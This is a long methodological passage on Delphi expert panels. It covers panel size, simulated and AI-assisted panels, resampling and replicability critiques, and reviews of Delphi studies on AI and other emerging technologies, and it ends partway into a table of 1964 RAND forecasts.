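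Simulated panels may be more useful for testing a questionnaire. In the ransomware study, one question about ransom payments gave both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, so their estimates were far below those of the human experts. Clearer wording removed most of the difference. Organisers who can get only an hour of a specialist's time could use a simulated panel to find such problems first.

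### The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi

Speed and Metwally (2025) argue in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* that six senior experts are enough if a language model supplies the published evidence and a skilled facilitator interprets the answers. Google employed both authors and funded the work, which used its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert statements, on subjects such as concussion and back pain, using only evidence available when the experts met. The results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions (95 per cent), but the discussion section gives 84 per cent of 32. Both figures may overstate Gemini's judgement, because the statements date from 2012 to 2024 and may have been in its training data. Telling it to use only older evidence would not remove what it had learned. Lorenz and Fritz reduced this risk by choosing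 two human studies published after their models' training data ended.

The second test used new answers from six sleep specialists and Gemini, collected by having them rate 20 statements about insomnia. Gemini was on the same side as most of the specialists on 19. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping pill, which Gemini endorsed based on short-term results, while the specialists had mixed views and worried about the lack of long-term data. This is only one item, but it is the most like a question about an emerging technology.

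In the third test, panels of six judged statements about endurance and strength training. They reached consensus on 132 of 143 statements in the first study and on all 159 in the second. These totals depend on a generous definition of consensus. Only 60 of the 159 statements had what Speed and Metwally call strong consensus, which requires at least 75 per cent of the panel to agree for shared reasons. Another 94 had "conditional consensus", which means the ratings varied but the facilitator judged the written reasons compatible. A third category covers agreement of 67 to 74 per cent, which a panel of six can reach only if the organisers round four out of six up to 67.

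The claim that six experts are enough rests on saturation. The facilitator sorted the experts' reasons into seven types, such as evidence, experience and practicality, and found that the sixth expert added no new type and no point that would change a conclusion. The facilitator did all the sorting alone and also wrote the questionnaire with Gemini's help. The experts mainly responded to a long list of prepared statements, so the test shows little about whether six people could have produced the list. There was only one round, so nobody could reconsider after seeing the group's answers.

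### Independent judgement or published opinion

The specialists in the insomnia study used all seven types of reason. Gemini's reasons included evidence, principles and conditions, but never experience, practical constraints or the need to change a treatment over time. This suggests that the model was summarising the literature, which is valuable when there is a lot of it and the experts are short of time.

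Lorenz and Fritz's results support this. When they hid the names of the AI agents and the tests, the panels' estimates stopped tracking the true figures, and on two of the three tests the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below zero. The panels had done well because the models already had information about the agents or could reason from their descriptions. Such information is a legitimate basis for an estimate, but a model can't have it about a device that hardly anyone has described.

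A model would have little information about the lactate patch beyond the inventors' own papers, so it would tend to repeat their optimism, as would any panellist who had read them. Counting the model as an eighth panellist would then make the agreement look stronger without adding evidence. Participants in the workshop on AI risk similarly worried that simulated experts might perform poorly on highly technical and new subjects.

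A model can still contribute information about older devices from its training data. This may include how hospitals dealt with false alarms from heart monitors, which a sensor engineer may not know. The patch organisers could ask models from two companies for a list of issues, but only after the seven panellists have sent in their own, so that the models' lists don't influence theirs. The organisers could then check any new issue against its source and put it to the panel, marked as coming from a model. If they also collect the models' ratings, they should report them separately and leave them out of the median.

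## Panel sizes in practice, and whether a second panel agrees

Published Delphi panels vary so much in size that organisers can find a precedent for almost any number. Boulkedid, Abdoul and colleagues (2011), in *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, reviewed 80 studies from the three decades to 2009. The panels had between 3 and 418 members, according to Koppold, Breinlinger and colleagues (2024), in *International consensus on fasting terminology*. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the review's median as 17, with the middle half of the panels between 11 and 31. A panel of seven would have been smaller than at least three-quarters of the panels reviewed.

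*Selection of quality indicators for hospital-based emergency care in Denmark* classes 63 per cent of these studies as modified Delphi, meaning that they included a physical meeting.

Other reviews report similar panel sizes. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found fewer than 20 participants in many Delphi studies and up to 40 in most of the rest. Panels with fewer than 10 members are rare, but *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005) mentions a panel of five experts that identified dangerous drug interactions for pharmacists to watch for, and a panel of six that helped to plan training for primary care nurses. At the other extreme, one study invited 2,865 people and received 1,142 questionnaires.

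The size of a panel isn't always clear, because some experts don't complete every round. Koppold and colleagues contacted 45 experts on fasting, of whom 38 completed at least one questionnaire and 25 completed all five. Rivero Gutiérrez and Samino García (2020), in *Omnichannel Strategy and Consumer Behavior in Distribution Channels*, began with 18 people from the Spanish eyewear trade and lost seven after the first round. They describe their panel as 11 experts, though 18 could have proposed issues in the opening round. For an emerging technology, the number of experts in the opening round limits what the panel can think of, and the number who finish limits how much its votes can show.

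Organisers seldom have a strong reason for the panel size they choose. Akins and colleagues found that most had recruited whoever was available and affordable. Koppold and colleagues set a minimum of 25 after noting that no standard existed. *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians for the organization*, a study of heart care in Quebec, gives a better reason. Its organisers aimed for 40 people, about twice the median in Boulkedid's review, because they wanted both patients and clinicians. That explains why they needed a larger panel than usual, but the usual size is only a custom.

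### Where the recommended numbers come from

Rivero Gutiérrez and Samino García consider 5 to 15 participants optimal for a study like theirs, which has a broad subject and a small pool of similar experts. They cite a 2005 book by Thomas Saaty on the Analytic Network Process, a technique for weighing criteria against one another in complicated decisions, rather than a study of how well Delphi panels of different sizes perform.

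Shang reports that most panels have 8 to 20 members and recommends 8 to 23. The minimum of 8 reflects common practice, while the maximum of 23 appears to come from Akins and colleagues, who had 23 experts because they invited enough people to be sure of 15 replies.

Zulu and Netangaheni (2025), in *Peer education strategies validated through Delphi at an urban university in KwaZulu-Natal*, used 10 experts and attribute a range of 10 to 18 to earlier writers on the method. Okoli and Pawlowski, in their plan for a study of electronic commerce, proposed a minimum of 10 experts and a target of 18 for each panel, but did not test these sizes. Manyara and colleagues cite Okoli and Pawlowski among the sources for a suggested minimum of 10 to 25, and say that empirical research to justify it is lacking. Some writers also give a range of 20 to 50, but no identifiable study supports it.

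Other recommendations overlap with these but don't settle how large a panel should be. The Quebec study cites evidence that 5 to 20 people are generally enough, while Koppold and colleagues cite sources that favour 15 to 30. *Developing a consensus-based motivational care pathway for individuals with lower limb fractures*, the plan for a Delphi study, repeats a claim that adding experts beyond 25 or 30 produces no new ideas. That claim can't be true in general, because if one expert in 20 would raise an issue, a panel of 30 independent experts would still have a 21 per cent chance of missing it.

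*Sample size determination* gives more useful advice because it takes the kind of panel into account. It suggests about 10 to 30 people from one specialty, or 30 or more if the panel mixes groups such as clinicians, teachers and patients. By this standard, seven would be too few even for a panel of similar experts, and the patch panel would need at least 30 because it is deliberately mixed.

Only the RAND/UCLA manual has a range that begins at seven. In it, Fitch and colleagues recommend a minimum of 7 members, for variety, and "probably a maximum of 15", so that everyone can take part in the discussion. Khodyakov and colleagues cite the manual for a range of 9 to 18, which differs from the range it gives. The first RAND panels had nine members. Fitch and colleagues see nothing special about nine, and suggest that later organisers kept it because the original statistical rules applied to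 panels of that size.

The organisers of the patch study could therefore cite the manual to defend using seven panellists. But the range comes from experience of running meetings, and the manual assumes a thorough literature review and a prepared list of items. It also warns that if organisers invite exactly the number of people they need, one may well not turn up.

### Resampling one panel of 23

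Akins and colleagues tried to test whether a small panel was enough, and later writers often cite the result in support of small panels. Their panel was developing a tool for assessing patient safety in American hospitals. Its members had to know both patient safety and the criteria for a national quality award, and only about 100 people in the country qualified. The organisers wanted at least 15 replies, a minimum they set by rule of thumb, and expected 70 per cent of those recruited to answer. They recruited 23 people, and all of them replied.

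The experts rated 54 items from 1 (unimportant) to 4 (very important). Akins and colleagues applied the bootstrap, a common statistical technique, to the first-round ratings. For each item, a computer picks one of the 23 ratings at random, puts it back, and picks again until it has 23. Some experts' ratings will appear two or three times in this sample and others not at all. The computer calculates the sample's mean and repeats the process, here 1,000 times and then 2,000 times.

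For the first item, the real panel's mean was 3.64, and the averages over 1,000 and 2,000 resamples were also 3.64. The match was similar for nearly all the other items, and Akins and colleagues concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable results.

The average of many resamples was bound to be very close to the panel's own mean, because each pick is equally likely to be any of the 23 ratings and so has that mean as its expected value. The same would happen with any set of numbers, including seven throws of a die. For example, the patch panel's second ratings of the alarm item have a mean of 6.43, and the average of 1,000 resamples would almost certainly be within 0.1 of that.

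Two of the 54 items seem to be exceptions, probably because of copying errors. For item 14, the mean was 2.53 in the real panel but 2.83 over 2,000 resamples, and for item 39 it went from 3.22 to 3.48. Resampling could hardly produce differences that large. The figures for 2,000 resamples of item 14 are all identical to those for item 15, and the figures for item 39 are all identical to those for item 48.

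Akins and colleagues were also reassured by a fall in the standard deviation, a measure of spread, which went from 0.57 to 0.12 on the first item. This fall doesn't show any extra agreement, because 0.57 is the spread of the experts' individual ratings and 0.12 is the spread of the resampled means. Means always vary less than individual ratings. Their expected standard deviation here is about 0.57 divided by the square root of 23, which is 0.12.

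The 95 per cent confidence interval for that item also shrank, from 3.39–3.88 to 3.63–3.65. The narrow interval was calculated as if 1,000 computer-generated means were 1,000 more experts. The wide interval is the better guide to what other experts might think, though it still assumes that the 23 were drawn at random from everyone who qualified.

The variation between bootstrap resamples can show how fragile a result is, but Akins and colleagues did not examine it for the final decisions on which items to keep. If the patch organisers resampled the seven second ratings of the alarm item, at least five would be 7 or higher in 68 per cent of the resamples. The item would therefore fail a 70 per cent threshold, which the real panel met, about a third of the time.

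Even this may be too favourable, because a resample can contain only opinions that somebody on the panel already holds. If seven sensor engineers all rated the item 2, all 1,000 resamples would be unanimous, even though nurses might rate it 9.

The study therefore can't show that a second group of 23 experts would have agreed with the first, and it offers even less support for a panel of seven. Akins and colleagues warn that the bootstrap may be inaccurate with fewer than 20 people, very lopsided ratings or extreme outliers, and all three apply to the patch panel's alarm item.

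Akins and colleagues used only first-round responses, and by "stability" they meant that the mean hardly changed under resampling. They did not test whether panellists kept the same opinions from one round to the next, so their study does not support Shang's description of it as evidence that 23 participants give stable responses over several rounds.

### Resampling hundreds of participants

Manyara and colleagues had much better data for this purpose, from the first rounds of three large surveys. In two, participants rated what researchers should include in reports of clinical trials. One covered trials that use indirect measures of benefit, and the other covered trials of social and psychological treatments. In the third, patients and clinicians rated which outcomes trials of burn care should measure. Removing people who had skipped an item or answered "unsure" left 175, 333 and 553 participants.

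For each survey, Manyara and colleagues calculated every item's median rating among all the participants. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 20 people, in which the same person could appear more than once, and counted how many of each sample's medians matched the full group's. They repeated this for larger samples, up to 500 people. The table shows the typical share of medians that matched, which they call replicability.

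| People in each sample | Indirect measures (22 items) | Social and psychological treatments (77 items) | Burn care (88 items) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| 40 | 77% | 71% | 81% | 76% |
| 60 | 82% | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| 80 | 86% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| 160 | 86% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| 200 | 91% | 88% | 91% | 90% |

A sample of 20 therefore got about a third of the medians wrong, if the full group's medians count as right. Manyara and colleagues had defined 80 per cent as high replicability, and on that basis recommend at least 60 to 80 participants for a survey of mixed groups. For a single group, such as clinicians, they think 20 to 30 may be enough, although replicability at that size was still only 64 to 77 per cent, not much better than for mixed groups. They accept this partly because different groups tend to agree on most items.

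The measure counts a sample median of 7 as a failure if the full group's median is 8, just as it would a median of 2. Few readers of a Delphi study would care about the difference between 7 and 8, so a share of 67 per cent may mean that the sample came to nearly the same conclusions as the full group.

In another way, the measure makes small panels look more reliable, because it compares each sample with a large group that includes the same people. Replicability usually means that two separate small panels would agree with each other, which is harder to achieve. If two samples of 20 each match the full group on 67 per cent of items, they might both match it on as few as 45 per cent (0.67²), though they would sometimes also agree with each other where both differ from the full group.

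Manyara and colleagues also counted how many items reached consensus, which required at least 70 per cent of participants to rate an item as critical and fewer than 15 per cent to rate it as unimportant, or the reverse. The average barely changed with sample size, from 69 per cent of items in samples of 20 to 68 per cent in samples of 500, but results varied much more between small samples than between large ones. The count also doesn't show which items reached consensus, so two panels of 20 could each agree on 15 items out of 22 and still produce different lists.

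#### What this says about seven

The study provides no direct evidence on panels of seven, because its smallest samples had 20 people. The shares were also changing fastest at the smallest sample sizes, so extending the curve to smaller panels is risky.

Suppose that 25 per cent of a large group rate a hypothetical item 6 or lower, 20 per cent rate it 7, 25 per cent rate it 8 and 30 per cent rate it 9, so the median is 8. A random sample of 61 people would have the same median 78 per cent of the time, and a sample of 21 would have it 65 per cent of the time, both close to the averages that Manyara and colleagues found. A sample of seven would have it only 48 per cent of the time. Real items differ, and some get such one-sided ratings that any seven people would give the large group's median.

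The results call for caution when applied to a new technology for other reasons too. The participants rated prepared items on subjects that many people knew well. Manyara and colleagues left out nearly a quarter of the original participants, who had skipped an item or answered "unsure". On a panel about the lactate patch, most members may be unable to judge some items. All the ratings also came from the first round, before feedback, which can move two panels' ratings in different directions.

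Manyara and colleagues summarise a 2016 study in which Yoshida and colleagues resampled a group of 90 people who had scored research priorities. The scoring used a method from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which combines many people's opinions but is not a Delphi method. The minimum group size depended on the criterion used. The ranking of priorities became stable at 45 to 55 people, but reproducing 80 per cent of the results took 85.

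### Two panels on the same questions

The most direct way to find out whether a second panel would agree is to recruit one. Dalkey's comparisons of student groups at RAND came close, but the groups all came from one pool of similar people.

The most important test with real experts is a 1998 study by Paul Shekelle and colleagues, which Fitch and colleagues describe. Medical societies nominated experts on two operations: coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, which removes the womb. For each operation, the researchers randomly assigned the experts to three panels. The panels separately applied the RAND/UCLA method to the same list of imaginary patients.

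Agreement depended on the operation. The heart panels agreed well on when revascularisation was appropriate and even better on when it was necessary. The hysterectomy panels rated only appropriateness, and their agreement was "less than adequate", though comparable to that of other methods. Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels agree best when the research is solid and the outcomes are fairly objective. They rightly call this a conjecture, because a comparison of two operations can't separate the effect of stronger evidence from that of other differences between them.

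If the conjecture is right, a panel on a new technology is in a worse position than the hysterectomy panels were. Doctors had been performing hysterectomies for generations, whereas nobody has run a trial of the patch. Shekelle's three panels also had the best chance of agreeing, because their members were randomly assigned from the same nominations. Panels that two research teams each built from their own contacts would probably agree less.

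In the malware study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, the two small discussion groups reached very different judgments, which made the study an unplanned test of whether a second panel would agree with the first. A single discussion among all the experts might have hidden this disagreement.

Software can't replace a second panel. Fitch and colleagues describe a program from Erasmus University in Rotterdam that showed doctors an expert panel's views on treating an enlarged prostate. For one type of patient, the program gave a 96 per cent chance that the same panel would rate surgery appropriate again, and a 98 per cent chance for alpha-blockers, a type of drug. It calculated these figures from a statistical model of the panel's ratings of all the imaginary patients. The model can smooth out an odd rating, but like the bootstrap, it is based only on the opinions of people who were on the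 panel.

#### How much agreement to expect

Two panels can reach different verdicts by chance, even if the organisers choose both at random from the same experts. Suppose that 80 per cent of experts accept an item and the consensus threshold is 75 per cent. A panel of seven would need six votes to accept the item and would get them 58 per cent of the time. Two such panels would reach the same verdict only 51 per cent of the time. Two panels of 20 would agree 69 per cent of the time.

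Agreement between panels also depends on whether the organisers compare exact medians or broad classes. For the invented item above, with a median of 8, two random panels of seven would give exactly the same median about 35 per cent of the time. But both medians would be between 7 and 9 86 per cent of the time, so the RAND/UCLA method would usually put the item in the same class. A small panel's broad verdicts can therefore be replicable even when its exact scores are unreliable. Ranking items by small differences in their medians makes little sense when a second panel might easily reverse the order.

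Simple percentages of agreement can also mislead, because two panels that pass most items will often agree by accident. Suppose two panels each rate the patch study's 24 items. The first passes 16 and the second passes 15. They both pass 13 and both reject 6, so they agree on 19 of the 24, or 79 per cent. If each had passed the same number of items at random, they would have agreed on 13 items on average, or 54 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

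κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.55. The panels achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 24 items this figure is uncertain, so the organisers should also publish the five items on which the panels differed.

#### Running a second panel

Khodyakov and colleagues acknowledge that critics find Delphi results hard to reproduce. They recommend running at least two panels at the same time, with the same questions and experts assigned at random. For the patch study, this would mean finding two people for each of the seven kinds of knowledge and randomly assigning one to each panel. The team's list had 76 names, with at least four for each kind, so filling two panels might be possible.

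One panel of 14 would cost about the same, give a more precise median and be less likely to lose its only nurse. But its members would all see the same feedback, so if one persuasive comment shifted everyone's ratings, the organisers could not tell whether a different comment would have shifted them the other way. With two panels of seven, the organisers can still combine the 14 first ratings, because the members have not yet influenced one another, and then check whether the second ratings move in the same direction on both panels. For a new technology, where there is little other evidence to guide the discussion, two panels seem the better use of 14 people.

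If the study has only seven experts, splitting them into two panels is pointless. The organisers could instead send the four or five most important items to a few people who were not on the panel. Responding would take each person perhaps ten minutes. Several strong objections would be a clear warning about the panel's judgements.

Agreement between panels shows that the result doesn't depend much on who was chosen, but both panels may make the same mistake. Fitch and colleagues describe a more demanding check, in which researchers followed heart patients whose treatment a panel's criteria classed as necessary. After adjustment for other differences, patients who had received the treatment were less likely to die than those who had not. They also reported fewer symptoms. The equivalent for the patch would be to track what happens on the first wards that use it.

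### What reporting standards ask about size and consensus

Two recent standards cover how to report consensus studies. ACCORD, the ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document, is for biomedical research, and DELPHISTAR is for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Khodyakov and colleagues point out that such checklists help authors describe a finished study, but don't help them plan one or help readers judge its quality.

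RAND's checklist for judging quality, the Delphi Critical Appraisal Tool, has 16 questions, which the reader answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Four concern the core features of the method. None of the 16 sets a minimum number of panellists.

The closest is a question about dropout, where readers confirm that the final panel was large enough "for a reliable summary of expert views". The tool doesn't define "large enough", so a reader who thinks a panel needs 8 to 23 people and one who thinks it needs 60 to 80 could answer differently about the same study. The question is also not one of the core four, where a "no" should lower the study's overall grade by at least one level. A single "no" to any other question may not lower the grade at all, so a study could finish with three panellists and still receive the top grade.

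The tool's guidance on consensus is firmer. Under it, organisers should determine consensus statistically, for example by requiring 75 per cent of ratings to be above a certain point on the scale. They should also choose their methods of analysis in advance, and preferably publish or register the plan. But the tool doesn't cover how many votes the percentage represents, or how often a panel drawn from an evenly split profession would reach it by chance.

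*Sample size determination* asks for a fuller justification, in which authors state who is on the panel, how many people they wanted and why, how many rounds they planned, how they defined consensus, and what they would do about dropout. The patch organisers could do this in a few lines. They wanted seven people, one for each kind of knowledge the questions required, and they filled all seven places. They planned two rounds. Consensus meant at least 75 per cent of the final ratings at 7 or higher, which is six votes out of seven, five out of six or four out of five. If anyone left, they would name the kind of knowledge the panel had lost.

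## Delphi studies of new technologies, and how old forecasts turned out

Organisers can use a panel's answers as a list of issues or as evidence of what a whole field thinks. The second use requires many more people, and the organisers of small studies do not always distinguish between the two. Some panels also make forecasts, and researchers have checked a few of the older forecasts to see how many came true.

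### Seven to sixteen experts

The malware study by Murray and colleagues, in which seven experts estimated how much a language model would help criminals, is among the smaller published Delphi studies. The researchers concede that so few people might make the results less reliable, but cite Akins and colleagues' view that organisers can use a small sample "with confidence" when a field has few experts. This is weak support for a panel of seven, because Akins and colleagues had 23 panellists and never recruited a second panel.

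Some of the seven experts also noticed that, because they saw the hacking puzzles in order of difficulty, they felt inclined to raise their estimates each time. Part of the rise, from about 28 per cent for the easiest puzzle to 58 per cent for the hardest, may therefore come from the order of the questions. A larger panel would have had the same problem. The organisers could have avoided it by presenting the puzzles in random order and collecting private first estimates before any discussion.

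In *From Idea to Implementation*, Yadav, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) asked experts to describe the opportunities and limitations of language models in software development instead of estimating probabilities. They contacted 36 experts, whom they found through Google Scholar, fellow researchers and acquaintances. Eleven replied, seven of them researchers and four from industry. The experts wrote freely under headings such as code generation, quality assurance and bias, and some used only one or two headings. The study had no feedback or second round, so it was not a Delphi study, but the replies resemble those from an opening round.

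The experts' reports work well as a list of issues, because a single concrete report is enough to put an issue on it. For example, one engineer's team wrote code in a language it knew, used a model to translate it into Python, and relied on ordinary software tests to catch mistakes. Another expert warned that a model may misread an ambiguous instruction and produce code that nobody wanted.

Yadav and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that experts have a positive outlook on the technology, and they report that the overall opinion was positive. Eleven replies can't confirm the hypothesis, even if all were favourable, because they came from fewer than a third of the people contacted and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The researchers argue that they avoided group bias because the experts did not know one another, but strangers can still share an outlook if one team has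 picked them from its own circle.

*Generative AI powered social robots in education* describes a two-round Delphi with 16 panellists who specialised in educational technology and in how people and robots interact. They began by proposing opportunities, challenges and possible roles for the robots. If each expert independently had a one-in-ten chance of mentioning an issue, a panel of 16 would have an 81 per cent chance of raising it, compared with 52 per cent for a panel of seven.

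### Twenty to thirty experts

Abdi, de Witte and Hawley (2021), in *Exploring the Potential of Emerging Technologies*, asked whether ten technologies, from voice assistants to exoskeletons, could help older people who need care and support. They took the technologies from an earlier review and matched each one with the kinds of need it might meet, such as mobility or social life. This gave them 37 items, one of which was that self-driving vehicles had "the potential to meet older people's mobility needs" within ten years.

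The researchers invited 150 people, including authors, conference speakers, journal editors and experts who had contributed to a parliamentary inquiry on ageing. Twenty-one completed the first round and 16 the second, although the researchers had wanted at least 20. All but two of the 21 worked at universities, though the invitation had also been open to people in government and to health and social care staff.

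Between rounds, the panellists received their own ratings, the group's ratings, and a summary of the arguments for and against each technology. Abdi and colleagues had decided beforehand that an item counted as agreed if at least 70 per cent of the panel took the same side, which meant 12 votes on the final panel of 16.

Voice assistants passed for all five kinds of need. Some others, including AI-based apps and homes with connected devices, showed promise for basic self-care and access to health care. The experts were more doubtful about robots, exoskeletons and virtual reality, which they expected to run into technical problems and reluctance among older people.

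Experts can easily agree that a device "has the potential" to help, and in 2030 it will be hard to say whether the panel was right. Abdi and colleagues mention a study in which older people stopped using Amazon's voice assistant, partly because they found no essential use for it. That doesn't contradict the panel, since a device can have potential and still go unused. Abdi and colleagues saw the experts' answers as a first step, to be followed by checks with older people.

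Panellists who start from a prepared list may also add little to it. Abdi and colleagues invited suggestions, but nobody proposed a change to the items. In *Potential of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Denecke, May and Rivera Romero (2024) instead asked eight open questions in the first round, and the answers from 28 people led to 65 new items.

This modified Delphi ran from April to June 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers posted an invitation to a mailing list, wrote to 45 people individually, and offered group co-authorship to anyone who completed all three rounds. Twenty-three people answered the second questionnaire and 21 the third. The researchers had hoped for members from six continents but got them from three. Twenty of the final 21 worked at universities.

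Only two of the 21 panelists called themselves experts in language models. Seven had tried ChatGPT but knew only the basics of the technology behind it. Most of the panel had worked for more than ten years in their own fields, mainly computing, health informatics and medicine. They were probably better able to say where a hospital might use a language model than to predict how reliable the models would become.

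The panel agreed on 103 items. The expected benefits included faster diagnosis, more efficient handling of data and more personal care. The general risks were security breaches, misinformation for patients, ethical problems, biased decisions and inaccurate communication. Panellists also worried that health professionals would trust the systems too much.

The total of 103 is hard to interpret because the paper gives two rules for agreement. One required more than 75 per cent of the panel to choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. The other required an interquartile range of 1 or less, which shows only that the answers are close together. If 11 of the 21 panel members chose 3 (neither agree nor disagree) and the other 10 chose 4, the interquartile range would be 1, so the item would count as agreed under the second rule even though fewer than half the panel had accepted it.

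Denecke and colleagues also checked stability with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the same people's ratings in two rounds. They classed an item as stable if its ratings did not change significantly. This check is far too lenient for small panels. The exact version of the test leaves out panellists who keep their rating, and it can't reach significance at the usual 5 per cent level unless at least six people change theirs. Four of the seven members of the patch panel changed their rating of the alarm item, so the test would have classed the item as stable even if all four had moved from 1 to 9.

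In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi on how the European Union should govern AI. This kind of Delphi is designed to bring out disagreement rather than consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Twenty-two responded in the first round and 19 in the second. Of the 29 people who responded in total, only 12 took part in both rounds. Industry supplied two responses in the first round and one in the second.

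The experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were. They thought giving citizens a greater say in AI policy was desirable but not very likely. A single rating of "support" would have hidden this difference. The experts also expected the durability of the EU's rules to depend more on enforcement than on technical details or scope.

The ranking of the panel's concerns is much less reliable. On the dangers of AI to democratic societies, 55 per cent of the 22 respondents were especially concerned about the concentration of power and 46 per cent about disinformation, a difference of about two people.

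Ojanen and colleagues also departed far from the usual procedure. In the second round, the organisers asked new questions and referred only to general findings from the first, and seven of the 19 respondents were new. They wanted to hear as many views as possible, and the first round had produced too much text to send back in full. Because nobody rated the same item twice, the study can't show whether reading other people's arguments changed anyone's mind.

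### Panels of 83 and 272

With a larger panel, organisers can compare the answers of different kinds of expert. Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, studied how AI might affect chaplains and others who attend to patients' religious and existential needs. They invited about 30 people from each of five groups, including chaplains, heads of department and experts in the ethics of technology. Of the 149 invited, 102 completed the first round and 83 the second.

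Only 14 per cent of the people invited by Abdi and colleagues completed the first round. Winiger and colleagues may have done better because they recruited through professional networks, sent up to five reminders and gave a $50 voucher to everyone who finished. But people in such networks may share the organisers' interests.

Of those who gave a rating, 95 per cent agreed that AI can already help with administrative tasks, 84 per cent that it can help with documentation, and only 42 per cent that it can help with rituals or direct contact with patients. The panel was split on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, with 46 per cent judging that they did. There were few robust differences between professional groups.

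The experts largely agreed on practical safeguards, such as human oversight, but not on the theological and ethical reasons for them. A hospital could adopt the safeguards without resolving that disagreement. But if Winiger and colleagues had published only the safeguards, readers would have thought the profession more united than it was.

Panellists could answer "do not know", and the researchers left those answers out of the percentages. This is reasonable on a large panel but risky on a small one. Suppose four members of a panel of seven agree with an item, one disagrees and two don't know. Leaving out the last two gives 80 per cent agreement, enough to meet the percentage requirement for "strong agreement", although only 57 per cent of the panel agrees. Winiger and colleagues had a good check for this problem. Where at least 5 per cent of answers were "do not know", they worked out how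 many of these could switch to the opposite side before the result changed. In the example, counting both "do not know" answers as disagreement would remove the agreement.

The table compares the percentages that the four studies required for an item to pass. It shows how often an item would pass by chance if experts at large were evenly split, first on each study's own final panel and then on a panel of seven. It leaves out other conditions, such as limits on the interquartile range.

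| Study and share required | Votes on its own panel | Chance of passing | Votes on a panel of seven | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care technologies, at least 70% | 12 of 16 | 3.8% | 5 | 23% |
| Language models in health care, more than 75% | 16 of 21 | 1.3% | 6 | 6.3% |
| European AI policy, "low" consensus, more than 60% | 12 of 19 | 18% | 5 | 23% |
| European AI policy, "medium" consensus, more than 70% | 14 of 19 | 3.2% | 5 | 23% |
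| Spiritual care, "moderate" agreement, at least 60% | 50 of 83 | 4% | 5 | 23% |
| Spiritual care, "strong" agreement, at least 80% | 67 of 83 | Below 0.001% | 6 | 6.3% |

On a panel of seven, Ojanen and colleagues' low and medium levels would be the same, since both would require five votes.

The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They estimated the chance that each would lead within five years to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. If governments and companies carried on as before, they put the chance at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24. With practical precautions in place, they still put it above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24.

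The average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, was 21.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). If all 272 experts contributed to that average, a panel of seven with the same spread of opinion would have had a margin of error of at least 30 points either way, which is larger than the estimate.

Even the narrow interval shows only what experts believe. The researchers caution that the figures are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below the 10 per cent threshold. Experts may also have pictured different catastrophes, since the definition covered severe damage to democracy and privacy as well as deaths and financial losses.

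The estimates can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. If someone used an AI system to help make a biological weapon, for example, the result could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapons risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the experts didn't have to believe the overall chance was anywhere near that high. Organisers who want an overall figure should ask for it directly.

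A large panel doesn't make up for an unclear question either. The experts also rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, using a scale that described harm only to people and society. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, and the researchers left these risks out of their main chart.

### Limitations that newer models have overtaken

Yadav and colleagues published their paper in 2026, but they date the opinions in it to 2023 and exclude AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. At least one reply must be slightly later, since it mentions Gemini 1.5, which Google released in February 2024. One expert wrote that models might lack specialised programming knowledge and struggle with advanced programming. Models have since largely overcome these limitations. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Winiger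 and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude, under human supervision, to write the scripts for their statistical analysis.

Another common complaint in 2023 was that chatbots knew nothing more recent than their training data. That stopped being a general limitation once companies connected them to web search.

The expert who mentioned Gemini 1.5 also wrote that agents might take over many tasks that code then performed, or even the work of developers. This has turned out to be one of the most important remarks in the collection, but a panel voting in 2023 on which issues to keep might easily have dropped it as too speculative.

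Most of the risks on Denecke and colleagues' list remain, because they concern how people use a model as well as what it can do. A hospital can still send patients' records to an unregulated cloud service, however capable the model is. Staff may become more likely to overtrust a model as its mistakes become rarer. The accuracy tests the paper cites have become outdated much faster. In one, researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with a urologist's and found the quality of ChatGPT's inadequate, but that result is weak evidence about models released three years later.

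Organisers can allow for this by recording which version of a technology each panellist has used, and by separating faults in the product from problems with its use. On the patch panel, complaints about false alarms might be out of date with the next software version. The nurse reported that staff silence noisy monitors, and this may remain true for longer because it is a habit.

### The forecasts of 1964

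The best-known early Delphi study of technology is *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for RAND. They asked six panels about scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons over the next 10 to 50 years. About 80 people took part, an average of 13 to 14 per panel if nobody sat on more than one. The panellists first proposed possible developments, then estimated in later rounds when these would happen.

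Here are some of the forecasts whose outcomes are easiest to check. The dates are approximate medians.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon and return | About 1970 | 1969 |
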